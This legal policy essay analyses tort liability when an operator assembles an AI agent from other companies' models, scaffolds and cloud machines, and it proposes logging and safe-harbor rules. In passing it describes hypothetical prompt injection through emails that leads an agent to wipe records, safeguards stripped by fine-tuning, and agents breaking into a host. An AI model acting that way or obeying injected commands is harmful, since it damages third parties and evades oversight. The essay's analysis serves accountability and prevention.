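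The best-known ruling on AI components came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in which the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app sued the company and Google. She alleged that the company's founders had built the underlying model while they were engineers at Google, and that Google later supplied the company with cloud computing and paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed its technology and brought the founders back. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and told ABC7 News (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*) that it had not created "any component part of it".

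The judge allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her finding that Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" supported the theory of substantial participation. She counted access to Google's cloud infrastructure as part of that involvement, which could worry D. But she had to accept the mother's allegations as true at that stage, and they covered much more than renting out computers. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test the allegations. D offers E the same machines it offers everyone else, so it has much less to fear than a cloud company that also contributed the model and invested in the customer.

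E had no help from anyone's engineers, so E's victims would have to show that A's model or C's planner was defective in itself. In California, neither company could defend itself by blaming the software's autonomy, because a recent law, AB 316, rules out that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. They could still argue that their models were sound. A court can check whether a furnace heats metal safely, but a general model has no single function to check, so the victims would need to point to how it behaved. Ramakrishnan would help them by extending the malfunction doctrine to negligence law. Under that doctrine, a jury can infer from the way a product failed that it was defective. That inference would work if A's model had lied to E or broken into a stranger's computer unprompted. But if it had competently carried out a plan that nobody should have let run unsupervised,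 A could say that the fault lay in the system's design, which was E's work alone.

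## When later modification breaks the chain of causation

Even if A was careless or its model was defective, A can argue that E's later changes were a superseding cause of the loss, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. If E's removal of the approval steps was such a cause, A would owe nothing, even under joint liability.

### Tests for a superseding cause

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for courts to consider. Three are whether the later act caused a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's carelessness threatened, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, and whether it arose independently of the danger the defendant created. The other three are whether another person was responsible for it, whether that person acted wrongfully, and how blameworthy that person was. E acted independently and carelessly, which helps A, but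 leaving an AI agent running unattended is no longer extraordinary.

Even a crime does not always break the chain of causation. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an open board is careless because a thief might take one, so it would make little sense to excuse the hotel when a thief does. Under a *Restatement* rule that the California Supreme Court has approved, another person's act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act was "one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent".

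The *Restatement (Third)* drops the term "superseding cause" and applies a single test. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009). According to Open Casebook, a platform for free law textbooks, this version and the earlier one reach much the same conclusions.

Suppose A skipped tests that would have shown its model obeying commands hidden in strangers' emails. A fraudster then emails E's system and gets it to wipe a payment company's records. Skipping the tests was careless because it risked this kind of fraud, so A stays liable. Suppose instead that A's only carelessness was letting private medical records into its training data. The payment company's loss has nothing to do with that risk, so A would not be liable, even though the loss would not have happened without A's model.

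Some courts have also narrowed the older doctrine. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) no longer lets a merely negligent later act break the chain of causation, though a criminally reckless one still can. In a state with this rule, E's ordinary carelessness would reduce A's share of the blame but not end A's liability.

### The hole in the safety gate

New York product law protects manufacturers more when a customer disables a safety device. In 1965 Reed-Prentice sold Plastic Jewel Parts a plastic molding machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the molds while they closed. Plastic Jewel wanted to mold beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate. In 1971 Gerald Robinson, who was 17 and had worked there for three weeks, got his hand caught between the molds. A jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice.

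The state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, reversed in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980). The machine was safe when it left the maker, and the court held that a manufacturer is not responsible if a customer destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Reed-Prentice had known about the holes because its representatives had seen them in two identical machines at the plant, and it had written to Plastic Jewel to complain.

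Judge Jacob Fuchsberg, dissenting, pointed out that Plastic Jewel could not make its product on the machine without cutting the hole. Either a $200 change or a $400 to $500 change would have made the $28,000 machine safe. He compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a child. That comparison could apply to C if C knew that a particular customer was running its planner dangerously. It fits A less well, because A does not know who downloads its model.

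The same court limited the defense in *Hoover v. New Holland N. Am., Inc.* (2014). A farmer's post-hole digger had a plastic shield over its rotating parts. The shield kept hitting the ground and breaking, and the farmer eventually removed it without buying a $40 replacement. A 16-year-old girl later lost an arm when the machine caught her jacket. The court upheld an $8.8 million verdict because there was evidence that the shield was badly designed. Its makers knew it could hit the ground but had never tested it for that.

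The jury had assigned 67% of the liability to the companies and 30% to the farmer. Judge Robert Smith, dissenting, called this "soak-the-rich fact-finding". He asked whether anyone would have blamed the designer more than the farmer if both had been equally rich, and A could ask the same about E.

Another exception covers safety devices that are easy to remove. In a 1986 case about a forklift sold with a removable overhead guard, the New York Court of Appeals found that *Robinson* did not prevent a trial on whether the forklift was reasonably safe. An agent-building toolkit that lets users turn off approval steps in its settings resembles that forklift more than Reed-Prentice's machine. If C sold such a toolkit, it might not win simply by showing that E had changed the setting.

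### The meat grinder and the duty to warn

A manufacturer that defeats a design defect claim may still be liable for failing to warn. In 1993, 17-year-old Luis Liriano lost his hand and lower forearm in a grocery store's meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. Hobart had sold the grinder with the guard riveted on. In 1962 it began putting warnings on new machines against removing the guard, but this one was older. A jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the store.

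Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.*, explain that a federal appeals court asked the New York Court of Appeals whether a maker with a *Robinson* defense could still owe a warning. In 1998 the New York court answered yes. This is consistent with *Robinson* because a warning costs far less than a machine nobody can tamper with. But in *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc.* (1999), the New York Appellate Division declined to apply *Liriano* to a maker whose position differed from that of Hobart, which knew that users were routinely removing its guards.

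The federal court then went further, holding that even if the danger of a meat grinder is obvious, a jury may decide that users needed to be told a guard existed. The jury could also infer from the accident that a warning would have prevented it, unless Hobart proved otherwise. Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran thought this went too far, partly because Liriano could not read English.

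A's warning might be a sentence on the download page advising users to keep human approval for payments. If A left it out, E's victims could initially rely on the same inference. But E removed the approval steps on purpose, so A could probably prove that a warning would have made no difference. A victim's claim would be stronger if the user had never realized that approval was needed.

### What developers can expect people to do

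E could change or extend A's model in four main ways. The first is to add a scaffold, which developers plainly expect. Mukherjee and Chang note that Anthropic advertised "agent teams" in February 2026, that Google's documentation describes sub-agents that use tools without asking the user each time, and that OpenAI's developer kit has a setting for fully autonomous operation. Damage by an unattended agent is therefore a foreseeable risk. *Robinson* would probably not help A either, because a scaffold leaves the model's own safeguards in place. A would have to rely on the component-part rule instead.

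Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, is also foreseeable, because people download open-weight models partly to fine-tune them. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It did this to learn what outsiders might achieve, and it published the results. But a particular use of fine-tuning may fall outside the risk that made the release careless. If E trained A's model on E's own data to attack bank networks, A could argue that E had created the danger.

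Removing safeguards is as foreseeable as fine-tuning, but this is where *Robinson* helps A most, because E would be deliberately destroying a safety feature. The victims' best answer is *Hoover*, where a plastic shield broke in normal use. Safeguards that fail under ordinary requests are like that shield, while those that hold until somebody retrains the model are more like the gate in *Robinson*. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, and *Robinson*'s language about "consciously bypassing" them does not fit that case well.

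It is foreseeable that models will be combined, but not how a given pair will behave, as the mixed results of Jiang and colleagues showed. This uncertainty does not necessarily excuse A, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. A has a better defense if C's planner would have caused the same loss with any other model in place of A's.

### Three statutory answers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, so it would not have covered A's model. For a covered model, the developer's duties would have extended to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and any copy "combined with other software". The bill's definition of a post-training modification listed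 all four of the changes above.

Under SB 1047, responsibility moved to whoever fine-tuned the model if they used at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, that much computation would cost about $16 million, more than 300 times E's budget. An earlier draft set the threshold at 25% of the original training computation, according to Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

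The final wording was flawed because, read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy below the threshold as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A copy that lost its safeguards through cheap retraining would not have counted until somebody connected it to a scaffold. The legislature presumably did not intend this, since the same bill required developers to plan for unsafe fine-tuning.

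Reed-Prentice would have lost under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, because the bill's substantial-alteration defense does not cover changes the developer should have expected. For other changes, the developer must show that the defense more likely than not applies. A court would also consider whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning.

The table shows whether the original developer would remain answerable for a modified model, assuming each law covered the model to begin with. The New York column covers only design claims. A "yes" does not mean the developer would lose.

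| Later change | New York's modification rule | SB 1047 | Future of Life Institute's product bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a scaffold | Probably yes | Yes | Yes, if foreseeable |
| Fine-tuning | No, if it made a safe model unsafe | Yes, below the threshold | Yes, if routine or foreseeable |
| Removing safeguards | No, unless they were badly designed | Yes, unless by fine-tuning above the threshold | Yes, if the release foreseeably made it possible |
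| Adding another company's model | Probably yes | Yes, if the developer's model contributed materially to the harm | Yes, if foreseeable |

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a different defense, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame others, so A could argue that E's changes were a superseding cause.

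A company cannot tell a California jury that the model acted on its own, but it can call an expert to testify that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, which may have much the same effect. The Future of Life Institute's bill leaves less room for this argument because it also rules out the defense that a model acted unexpectedly.

Courts have begun to consider harm caused by AI outputs, though not yet in a case like E's. Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation & Regulation Guide* describes the 2025 ruling in *Garcia*, the case about the boy who killed himself after talking to chatbots, as the first federal decision to treat AI software as a product. Courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause, but the judge did not dismiss the mother's negligence and product claims on that ground. Because the case settled, no jury will decide whether the chatbots caused the death. In *Walters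 v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because he had suffered no actual damage.

### Each link and the next

Developers argue that they cannot police unlimited combinations. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair under 50 scaffolds would mean testing 247,500 systems. *Robinson* supports their argument because it held that a manufacturer need not "trace his product through every link in the chain of distribution".

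Critics answer that without liability for foreseeable changes, each party can blame another. E would blame A's model, A would blame E for removing the approval steps, and C would say it only supplied a plan. Mukherjee and Chang think the problem grows with the number of agents, until nobody can trace responsibility through the system.

The critics have the better argument on foreseeable changes, because A can learn how its model acts by testing it with a crude scaffold, rather than testing every combination. SB 1047 similarly required developers to assess the risk of later modifications before release, but after release they had to guard against unsafe modifications only in copies they controlled.

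A fears staying in the case mainly because of joint liability. Suppose a jury gave A 5% of the blame, as Liriano's jury gave Hobart. A's own share would be $100 million, but joint and several liability could make it pay nearly $2 billion. A judge who thinks that result unfair may be tempted to find that E broke the chain of causation, which would leave the victims with nothing from A. Many states avoid this by making defendants jointly liable only if their share of the blame exceeds a set level, often 50%. Under such a rule, A would still pay its $100 million, and the victims would bear E's share.

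## When the part that caused the harm cannot be identified

A jury can assign 5% of the fault to a developer only if somebody has shown that the developer's model helped to cause the loss. A victim normally has to prove that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Victims who cannot do that recover nothing, even if one of a few careless companies must have been responsible. Courts have relaxed this requirement in cases involving a hunting accident, a dangerous drug and asbestos.

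### Two hunters, one pellet

In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. A bird flew up between Summers and the other two, who both fired in his direction from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. Tice and Simonson had the same type of shotgun and size of shot, so nobody could tell which of them had fired the pellet that injured his eye.

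In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had been careless toward Summers, but he could not show which of them had injured him. Each was 50% likely to have done it, which is not "more likely than not", so under the usual rule Summers would have lost against both. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, because their carelessness had put Summers in the unfair position of having to pick one. Neither could prove it, so each was liable for the whole loss. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

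### A drug with hundreds of makers

Doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic estrogen, to prevent miscarriages until US regulators banned that use in 1971. It caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it. At least 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and pharmacists supplied whichever brand they had. Judith Sindell, who had needed surgery for a malignant tumor, could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took.

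In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court decided that alternative liability didn't fit, because only five companies were before it and the one responsible might not be among them. It created market-share liability instead. If a victim sues the makers of a "substantial" share of the drug, each pays a fraction of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that injured her. Over many cases, each company should pay for roughly the harm it did. Suppose 1,000 daughters each lose $1 million. A company with 10% of the market pays each of them $100,000, or $100 million in all. It would owe the same total if the 100 women injured by its pills could prove that it made them.

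Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay although it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. The New York Court of Appeals accepted that result in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989) and went further. It based each company's share on the national market and held companies liable even if they could prove that the victim's mother had taken another company's pills. The judges thought a company would gain a windfall if it avoided paying because its pill had a memorable shape. Only a company that had not sold DES for use in pregnancy could escape liability. Liability was several, so victims could not recover the shares of companies that had disappeared.

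### What the victim collects

Suppose X, Y and Z have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market for a product that causes a $10 million loss. All three were at fault, nobody knows whose unit did the damage, and Y is bankrupt.

| Rule | X pays | Z pays | Victim collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of cause | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability | $7.1 million | $2.9 million | $10 million |
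| Several liability, with fault set at the market shares | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| Market share, California or New York | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| California, if Z proves the unit was not its own | $5 million | Nothing | $5 million |
| New York, if Z proves the same | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |

The figures for joint and several liability are what X and Z each pay after splitting Y's share in proportion to their own. The California figure assumes that X's share stays at 50% when Z drops out. Several liability and market-share liability both produce $7 million, but under several liability all the companies sharing the loss contributed to it, while under market-share liability perhaps only one did.

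Under Washington State's version, courts presume that the remaining defendants have equal shares, but each can prove that its share was smaller. This gives companies a reason to keep good sales records. If Z proves its 20%, but X cannot prove its own share and nobody can prove Y's, X owes the other $8 million.

### Asbestos in Britain

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer almost always caused by breathing asbestos. Doctors cannot tell which exposure started it, so a worker who had breathed asbestos dust at several jobs could not prove a case against any one employer. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let such workers sue any employer that had wrongfully exposed them to a significant amount.

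The judges did not say how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer owed damages only in proportion to its share of the exposure. One test case concerned a Mr Patterson, who had worked for four firms. Two of them, responsible for 83% of the period of exposure, were insolvent, and so were their insurers, so the ruling would have left his family with about 17% of the damages. Parliament quickly reversed it with the *Compensation Act 2006*, which makes employers jointly and severally liable for mesothelioma, so either of the two solvent firms could have to pay everything. In the example of X, Y and Z, the victim would receive $7 million under the *Barker* rule and $10 million under the Act.

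The rule can make defendants liable even if they added little to the danger. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld the liability of an employer whose dust had added only 18% to the asbestos a worker was already breathing in the ordinary air.

British judges have limited the rule to causes that work in much the same way. In an earlier case, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a hospital carelessly gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby developed an eye disease. Four other conditions the baby had suffered could also have caused the disease, so the House of Lords overturned the judgment against the hospital.

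### How far these rules fit AI

In E's system, C's plans and A's actions both caused the loss, so the victims do not need *Summers* to prove causation. Their difficulty is in showing which model was defective. *Summers* does not help with that, because the court shifted the burden of proving causation only after finding that both hunters had been careless.

*Summers* fits better if a scaffold sends each step to whichever of several models is cheapest at that moment. Suppose one of two models issued the command that wiped a company's records, and the logs do not record which. If the company can prove that both developers carelessly released models prone to that error, the developers are like Tice and Simonson, and the burden shifts to each of them to prove that its model did not issue the command. The burden does not shift if only one developer was careless.

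Whether it is fair to shift the burden also depends on who has the evidence. *Summers* said that defendants are ordinarily far better placed than the victim to explain what happened, though *Sindell* later held that the burden can shift even when they are not. C is well placed because its planner runs on its own servers, where C can record every request and reply, but A is no better placed than the victims because its model runs on E's rented machine.

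Market-share liability is hard to apply to AI models because courts have insisted that the competing products be interchangeable, and AI models are not. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, found that this requirement had limited the method to only five products besides DES, including a vaccine, a gasoline additive and asbestos brake pads. Rostron would keep the method but adjust each company's share for the danger of its product. If tests showed that Z's model made the harmful error six times as often per task as X's or Y's, the shares would change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 25%, 15% and 60%. X would owe $2.5 million and Z $6 million, so the victim would collect $8.5 million.

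Rostron, who had represented plaintiffs in lawsuits over gun violence, suggested using the injuries traced to particular gunmakers to divide liability for the untraced ones. The same method could work for AI once enough incidents have been traced. He concedes that no such method works if only one company's products have the defect, or if nobody knows how old the product is, and therefore which period's data to use. Both problems are likely with AI, because a hidden tendency to deceive may come from one developer's training, and developers often update a hosted model without renaming it.

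Measuring the market would be harder still. Because A gives its model away, it has no sales to count, and one download may lead to millions of tasks or none. People also copy models from one another and build new ones from them. Even for DES, which companies sold by the pill, it took years of litigation to work out market shares in California. The market for paid business services would be easier to deal with, because a victim could sue a "substantial" share of it by naming the three companies that dominate it.

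The British approach would work if the possible causes were two models that each tend to send payments to the wrong account. But if they are a model's error, a stolen password and a bad setting chosen by E, the case looks more like *Wilsher*. *Fairchild* also dealt with a gap in medical science, and Lord Rodger thought its exception was for cases where it was "inherently impossible" for the victim to prove the cause. With software, somebody could usually have identified the cause by keeping a log, so courts have less reason to relax the rules on proving causation and legislatures have more reason to require logs.

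### Logs, identifiers and missing records

A useful log would record, for each step, the model and version that ran, the exact text it received and returned, the tool it used, and whether a human approved the action. An expert could then see whether a harmful command first appeared in C's plan or in A's response to it. The expert could also give each model the same text many times to see how often it made the same mistake. Anyone can run this test on A's model, but C's model can be tested only if C has kept the old version.

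Mukherjee and Chang propose putting such evidence into a graph that links every person, company and AI system involved. A court would consider how each AI system pursued goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as substitutes for intent, foresight and care. A jury could use the graph to see how A, C and E's choices fit together, but only if the records behind it survive.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's messages and requests that shows which system is acting and who is responsible for it. With such labels, Hugging Face might have known immediately whose agents had broken in. Identifiers work only if neither the agent nor its operator can remove them, so they are weakest against operators who want to stay anonymous.

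E also has a motive to delete or edit logs after a disaster. C could keep its own copy of what it sent. A scaffold could also regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of the log with an outside party, so that any later change could be detected.

Courts can respond to missing records with an adverse inference, which means assuming that the records would have hurt whoever failed to produce them. The record-keeping rule in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill works this way, and the records it covers include logs of model behavior. It would help E's victims with C, but it has two weaknesses:

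- The duty falls only on developers, and A cannot log what happens on E's machine. Even if a court counted E as a developer too, an inference against E would be worth little, because E already owes far more than $50,000.
- The inference goes to whether a model was defective, not to which model caused the harm.

A legislature could fix the second weakness by presuming that a hosted model produced the harmful step if its supplier failed to keep the records. That would be reasonable for C, which can keep them cheaply, but not for A.

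### Limits on joint liability

Joint and several liability spares victims much of this trouble, but many US states apply it only to defendants whose share of the fault reaches a threshold. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), the most common thresholds are 50% and 51%. Pennsylvania uses 60%. Nevada and Oregon generally apply several liability in negligence cases but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

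If a jury set the fault of X, Y and Z at 50%, 30% and 20%, X would owe the full $10 million in a state with a 50% threshold. In a state with a 51% threshold, X would owe $5 million, and the victim would collect $7 million in total.

In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide blame when an AI system causes harm. The 199 participants, Americans recruited online, each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and a data loss. They divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, they divided the blame again among the other three. Finally, they learned a legal rule for turning fault into damages and could revise their answers while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

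About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. The AI got some of the blame in 97 verdicts. When participants had to reassign that blame, they moved at least part of it to the victim or the user in 73% of these verdicts. Some of this was rescaling, in which everyone else's share rose in proportion. In 27% of the verdicts that could be rescaled, the victim or user received more blame than rescaling would give them.

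One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. If the loss were $10 million and the user had no money, the victim would collect $3 million under several liability with the final shares. If the deployer had instead taken on all the AI's blame, the victim would have collected $5.5 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim would collect $7.5 million with the final shares, so the rule makes up for blame shifted to the user but not for blame shifted to the victim.

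The experiment found little sign that jurors will invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, as critics of joint liability worry. Of the 58 verdicts that cleared the deployer before participants learned about joint and several liability, only two changed to blame it afterward. Across all four rules tested, learning the rule raised the share of verdicts on the side of the threshold that favored the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a statistically significant effect.

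Nguyen and colleagues therefore want states to restore joint and several liability for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, as Nevada and Oregon preserve it for pollution. The evidence that a problem exists is stronger than the evidence that jurors won't exploit joint and several liability. Participants decided alone, without a jury's discussion, and nobody told them which party could pay. A jury that knew E had $50,000 and C had billions might behave differently, as Judge Smith suspected in the post-hole digger case.

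The cases also treated the AI's developer and deployer as one company, so the experiment did not test how jurors would divide blame between E and its suppliers. If C was careless in running its planner, the proposed exception would let the victims collect the whole loss from C. The exception might not cover A, because A only published a model that others deployed.

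## Designing the tool AI exemption

Whether a supplier qualifies for the tool AI exemption decides whether E's victims have to prove that it was careless.

An exemption can depend on what a system is, as with Aguirre's categories of weak, narrow and passive AI, or on what a supplier does, such as testing a model before release or acting on complaints. The difference matters in E's case because E turned A's model into an agent without A doing anything.

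### When a certificate expires

Suppose an auditor correctly certifies A's model as passive because, without other software, it only returns text. E then adds a scaffold, and the model starts sending emails and moving money. The certificate covers only the model on its own, so it should expire when the model is integrated with other software, and whoever integrates them should need a new certificate for the whole system.

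Narrow models are more likely to keep their status when combined with other components. AlphaFold connected to a scaffold still only predicts the shapes of proteins, but a general planner that calls fifty narrow tools is not itself narrow. Weak models are less likely to keep their status, because a stronger model can make up for what they lack. The weak category also has a loophole, since Aguirre measures a model's weakness "at the tasks for which it is intended". A developer could declare that its model is intended for research mathematics, where it falls short of experts, and not mention its skill at hacking.

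A new certificate for the whole system would bind only E, who can't pay. A's own test therefore has to cover possible integration with other components, so that A can be held liable without its liability depending on what strangers build.

### Testing a model as people will use it

A workable test would measure what a competent assembler could get the model to do. The auditor would connect the model to several scaffolds, including the best one publicly available, and count how many long tasks the system finishes without human help. The developer should not choose the scaffolds, because scores can vary widely between them and a developer seeking an exemption would pick one that made its model look weak.

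The auditor would also need to test the model in combination with others. MiniMax-M2.7 did far better on software repairs when it followed GPT-5.4's plans, but the pair beat GPT-5.4 alone by only eight percentage points. If the test counted only the pair's score, almost any model that can follow good instructions would lose its exemption because of another developer's planning model. If it counted only the pair's gain over the other model alone, once one strong free model existed, the next developer to release an equally strong one could claim to have added nothing. The auditor should report both figures, and a legislature would have to decide how much weight to give each.

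Test results also go out of date. A model that stays under the threshold with today's scaffolds could exceed it when somebody publishes a better scaffold. C could respond to a failed retest by adding safeguards or withdrawing its planner, but A can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model should therefore have to pass by a wider margin.

An exemption can still apply after assembly if it depends on a limit that the assembler cannot change. For example, C's server could require a person's approval before planning a payment. E could still write a script that approves everything, so C would need some way to check that a human was responding.

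All this costs money. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to a model from the same family as the attackers, and OpenAI provided that access free. This was an investigation, not a certification, but the sum is eight times what E has. Qualified testers are also scarce. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes four industry groups that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". Small developers may never apply, and Aguirre leaves it to companies, nonprofits and government agencies to work out how courts should treat those that don't.

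### Copyright's safe harbor

An exemption based on conduct avoids the problem of deciding what a model is. The best-known example is section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It protects online services from damages for their users' infringement if they meet certain conditions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists four activities that qualify:

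- carrying data, as an internet provider does;
- caching, which means keeping temporary copies;
- hosting what users upload;
- linking to material elsewhere, as a search engine does.

Suppose a user uploads a stolen song to a video site. The owner sends the site a notice that identifies the song, says where the copy is and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The site must remove the copy quickly and tell the user. A user who thinks this was a mistake can send a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site must then restore the song within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner reports having sued the user. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in either notice can owe damages.

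Hosts and search engines must also act without a notice if they have actual knowledge of infringement or "red flag" knowledge, which is awareness of facts that make infringement apparent. They cannot profit directly from infringement they are able to control, but they have no duty to search for infringement. All four kinds of service must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers and apply it reasonably.

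This partly addresses the problem of suppliers who prefer not to know. A host doesn't have to search for signs of trouble, but it can't ignore what it is told or what is obvious. However, a host that arranges to see very little will still rarely encounter a red flag.

### How Cox lost its protection

*BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, showed that a service can have a written policy and still lose the safe harbor. BMG, a music publisher, sued the same internet provider that later won in the Supreme Court.

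Cox ignored the first notice about a subscriber and sent warning emails after the second through seventh. Later notices led to brief suspensions, which the customer could at first end by clicking an acknowledgment. Cox considered terminating the account only after the thirteenth notice. Cox counted one notice per subscriber per day and reset the count every six months.

Even this policy was partly for show. In 2009 the manager in charge told his team that they could reconnect anyone they had terminated for infringement and restart the count. He called this "an unwritten semi-policy" and wrote that it would let Cox "collect a few extra weeks of payments". In September 2012 Cox stopped the routine reconnections, but by the court's count, terminations also fell from an average of 15.5 a month to fewer than one. A manager who decided not to terminate one repeat infringer noted that the customer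 paid over $400 a month.

Cox also refused to process notices from BMG's agent, Rightscorp, because they offered subscribers a settlement for $20 or $30. From late 2011 it deleted them unread, including all of the millions that Rightscorp sent on BMG's behalf. Cox argued that only people a court had found liable counted as repeat infringers. The judges rejected this reading and held that Cox had failed to apply its policy in any consistent or meaningful way.

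A jury had awarded BMG $25 million, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors they could find Cox liable if it "should have known" of the infringement. The appeals court required at least willful blindness. Losing the safe harbor therefore removed a defense but did not make Cox liable.

### Wrong notices

Notice systems also remove material that should have stayed up. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a random sample from 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine over six months. About 4% of the requests, or about 4.5 million across the full set at that rate, targeted material that did not match the work the sender said it copied. About 28% had features that raised clear questions about their validity. Most of the requests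 were automated, and the service providers the researchers spoke to said users seldom sent counter-notices.

These figures come from a single service and count doubtful requests, not proven errors. They still suggest what would happen if software let people complain about AI with little effort. Copyright complaints are also relatively easy to check, because the host can often compare two songs.

### Complaints about models and scaffolds

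A similar harbor could protect Hugging Face as a host of models, ClawHub as a host of add-on skills, the site that stores B's scaffold, and D. Each would stay under ordinary fault rules if it named somebody to receive complaints, acted on them and closed the accounts of people who repeatedly uploaded or ran dangerous software. A notice might allege one of several things:

| Allegation | Evidence | Can the host check it? |
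|---|---|---|
| A skill on ClawHub sends users' passwords to a stranger | The lines of code that do it | Usually, by reading the code |
| A system on one of D's machines is breaking into a payment company | The machine's internet address and the times of the attacks | Yes, from its own records |
| A downloadable model can run a cyberattack with a common scaffold | A successful test that others can repeat | Only with expensive testing |

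The evidence for the last allegation could serve as instructions for an attack, so the sender would have to submit it in confidence. It is also unclear who should be allowed to complain. Only a copyright owner or its agent can send a copyright notice, but no single person holds the right to be protected from hacking. If anyone could send a notice about a scaffold, B's rivals could use false notices to take down B's. Requiring the sender to show a repeatable test would discourage this, but it would also slow down people with real evidence.

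The rules for counter-notices would need to vary with the danger. If E sent D a counter-notice under the copyright procedure, D would have to restart E's system within 14 business days unless the victim had sued, which is a bad default for a system that is attacking someone. A legislature could instead let D keep a system like E's shut down until an independent tester has examined it, but require D to restore ordinary code quickly unless the complainant produces evidence.

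Removal does little once people have copied a model. Suppose 10,000 people download A's weights before the first complaint. Removing the file prevents further downloads from that host, but E already has a copy. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that even in copyright, a work can reappear on a site as a new copy that needs a new notice. A host could block files identical to one it had removed, but retraining a model even slightly produces a different file.

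A takedown harbor therefore suits Hugging Face, which can do little more than remove a file and close an account, but not A. It would let A earn protection by deleting its download page after a disaster, when that no longer helps. A should instead have to earn protection before release, through the tests with scaffolds and partner models described above. C can still cut off a dangerous customer, but under copyright's rule against duties to monitor, it would not have to look for one. For a service whose model plans each action, the harbor should require some monitoring for specified dangers.

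### What a harbor is worth

A safe harbor motivates a company to meet its conditions only if the company could be liable without it. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling for Cox, an internet provider that does not intend its customers to infringe copyright is not liable for their infringement, even outside the copyright safe harbor. Such a provider therefore has little reason to spend money on meeting the harbor's conditions.

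The earlier example shows when a harbor would change a company's behavior. In it, $1 million of monitoring cuts the expected harm from C's customers from $200 million a year to $10 million. In the middle row of the table, C sees a 4% chance that a court will find it had a duty to monitor, and it would be liable for its staff's mistakes once it started monitoring. The harbor protects C from all liability if it monitors.

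| Rule outside the harbor | C does not monitor | C monitors, no harbor | C monitors, with harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it intended the harm | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Liable if careless, but the duty to monitor is doubtful | $7.6 million | $11 million | $1 million |
| Strictly liable | $200 million | $11 million | $1 million |

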